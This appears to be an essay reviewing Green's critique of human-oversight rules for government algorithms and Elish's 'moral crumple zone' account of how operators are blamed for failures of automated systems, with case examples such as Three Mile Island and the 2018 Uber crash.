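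Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that most research shows people can't do what these policies require of them. Worse, he says, the policies make flawed systems look safe, so governments adopt algorithms they should have improved or rejected.

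In one of Green's examples, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider a defendant's risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court's concerns about errors and due process return. He also describes how Austria's employment service praised its algorithm's objectivity but responded to criticism by calling the algorithm a mere "second opinion".

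Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. Agencies could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. He doesn't want to leave algorithms in charge without people.

The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors. In the pooled experiments published since his article, people and AI did better together when the people were the better judges. These findings support his demand for evidence in each setting more than they support a general claim that oversight fails.

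His argument that oversight rules encourage bad systems relies on examples of officials and courts defending algorithms by pointing to human discretion. These examples don't show that the officials would have rejected the systems otherwise. Researchers could test this by comparing what similar agencies adopt with and without an oversight rule. Rejecting a flawed algorithm can also lead to worse decisions if staff working alone make more mistakes.

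Green cites experiments in which seeing a risk score led people to give risk more weight than other considerations. A judge who sees a score may therefore listen to a defendant and still be less open to other arguments than she realises. This partly answers those who might argue that the right to be heard justifies keeping a judge's discretion even if it doesn't reduce errors.

### Who takes the blame

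Elish argues that the nearest human operator often takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology rather than a driver.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, and operators shut off pumps helping to cool the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the readings the operators relied on were misleading. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off. The local police chief said soon afterwards that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

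A reviewer who has 10 seconds to approve each of an agent's actions could end up in a similar position. Her approval would be on record if something went wrong, but the record might not show how little time she had.

Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, so some of the blame was deserved. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer instead of the technicians. Her article is about how the public assigns blame, especially in the United States, not about legal liability. A few famous accidents can show that operators sometimes take the blame unfairly, but not how often this happens.

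Organisations could respond to Elish by giving reviewers enough time, information and authority to prevent the failures others might blame them for. The law could also make the organisation legally responsible, as SB 947 does by imposing its penalty on the employer rather than the reviewer. But the notice to a fired employee must state that a human reviewed the decision and name someone to contact, so the employee may still blame that person first.
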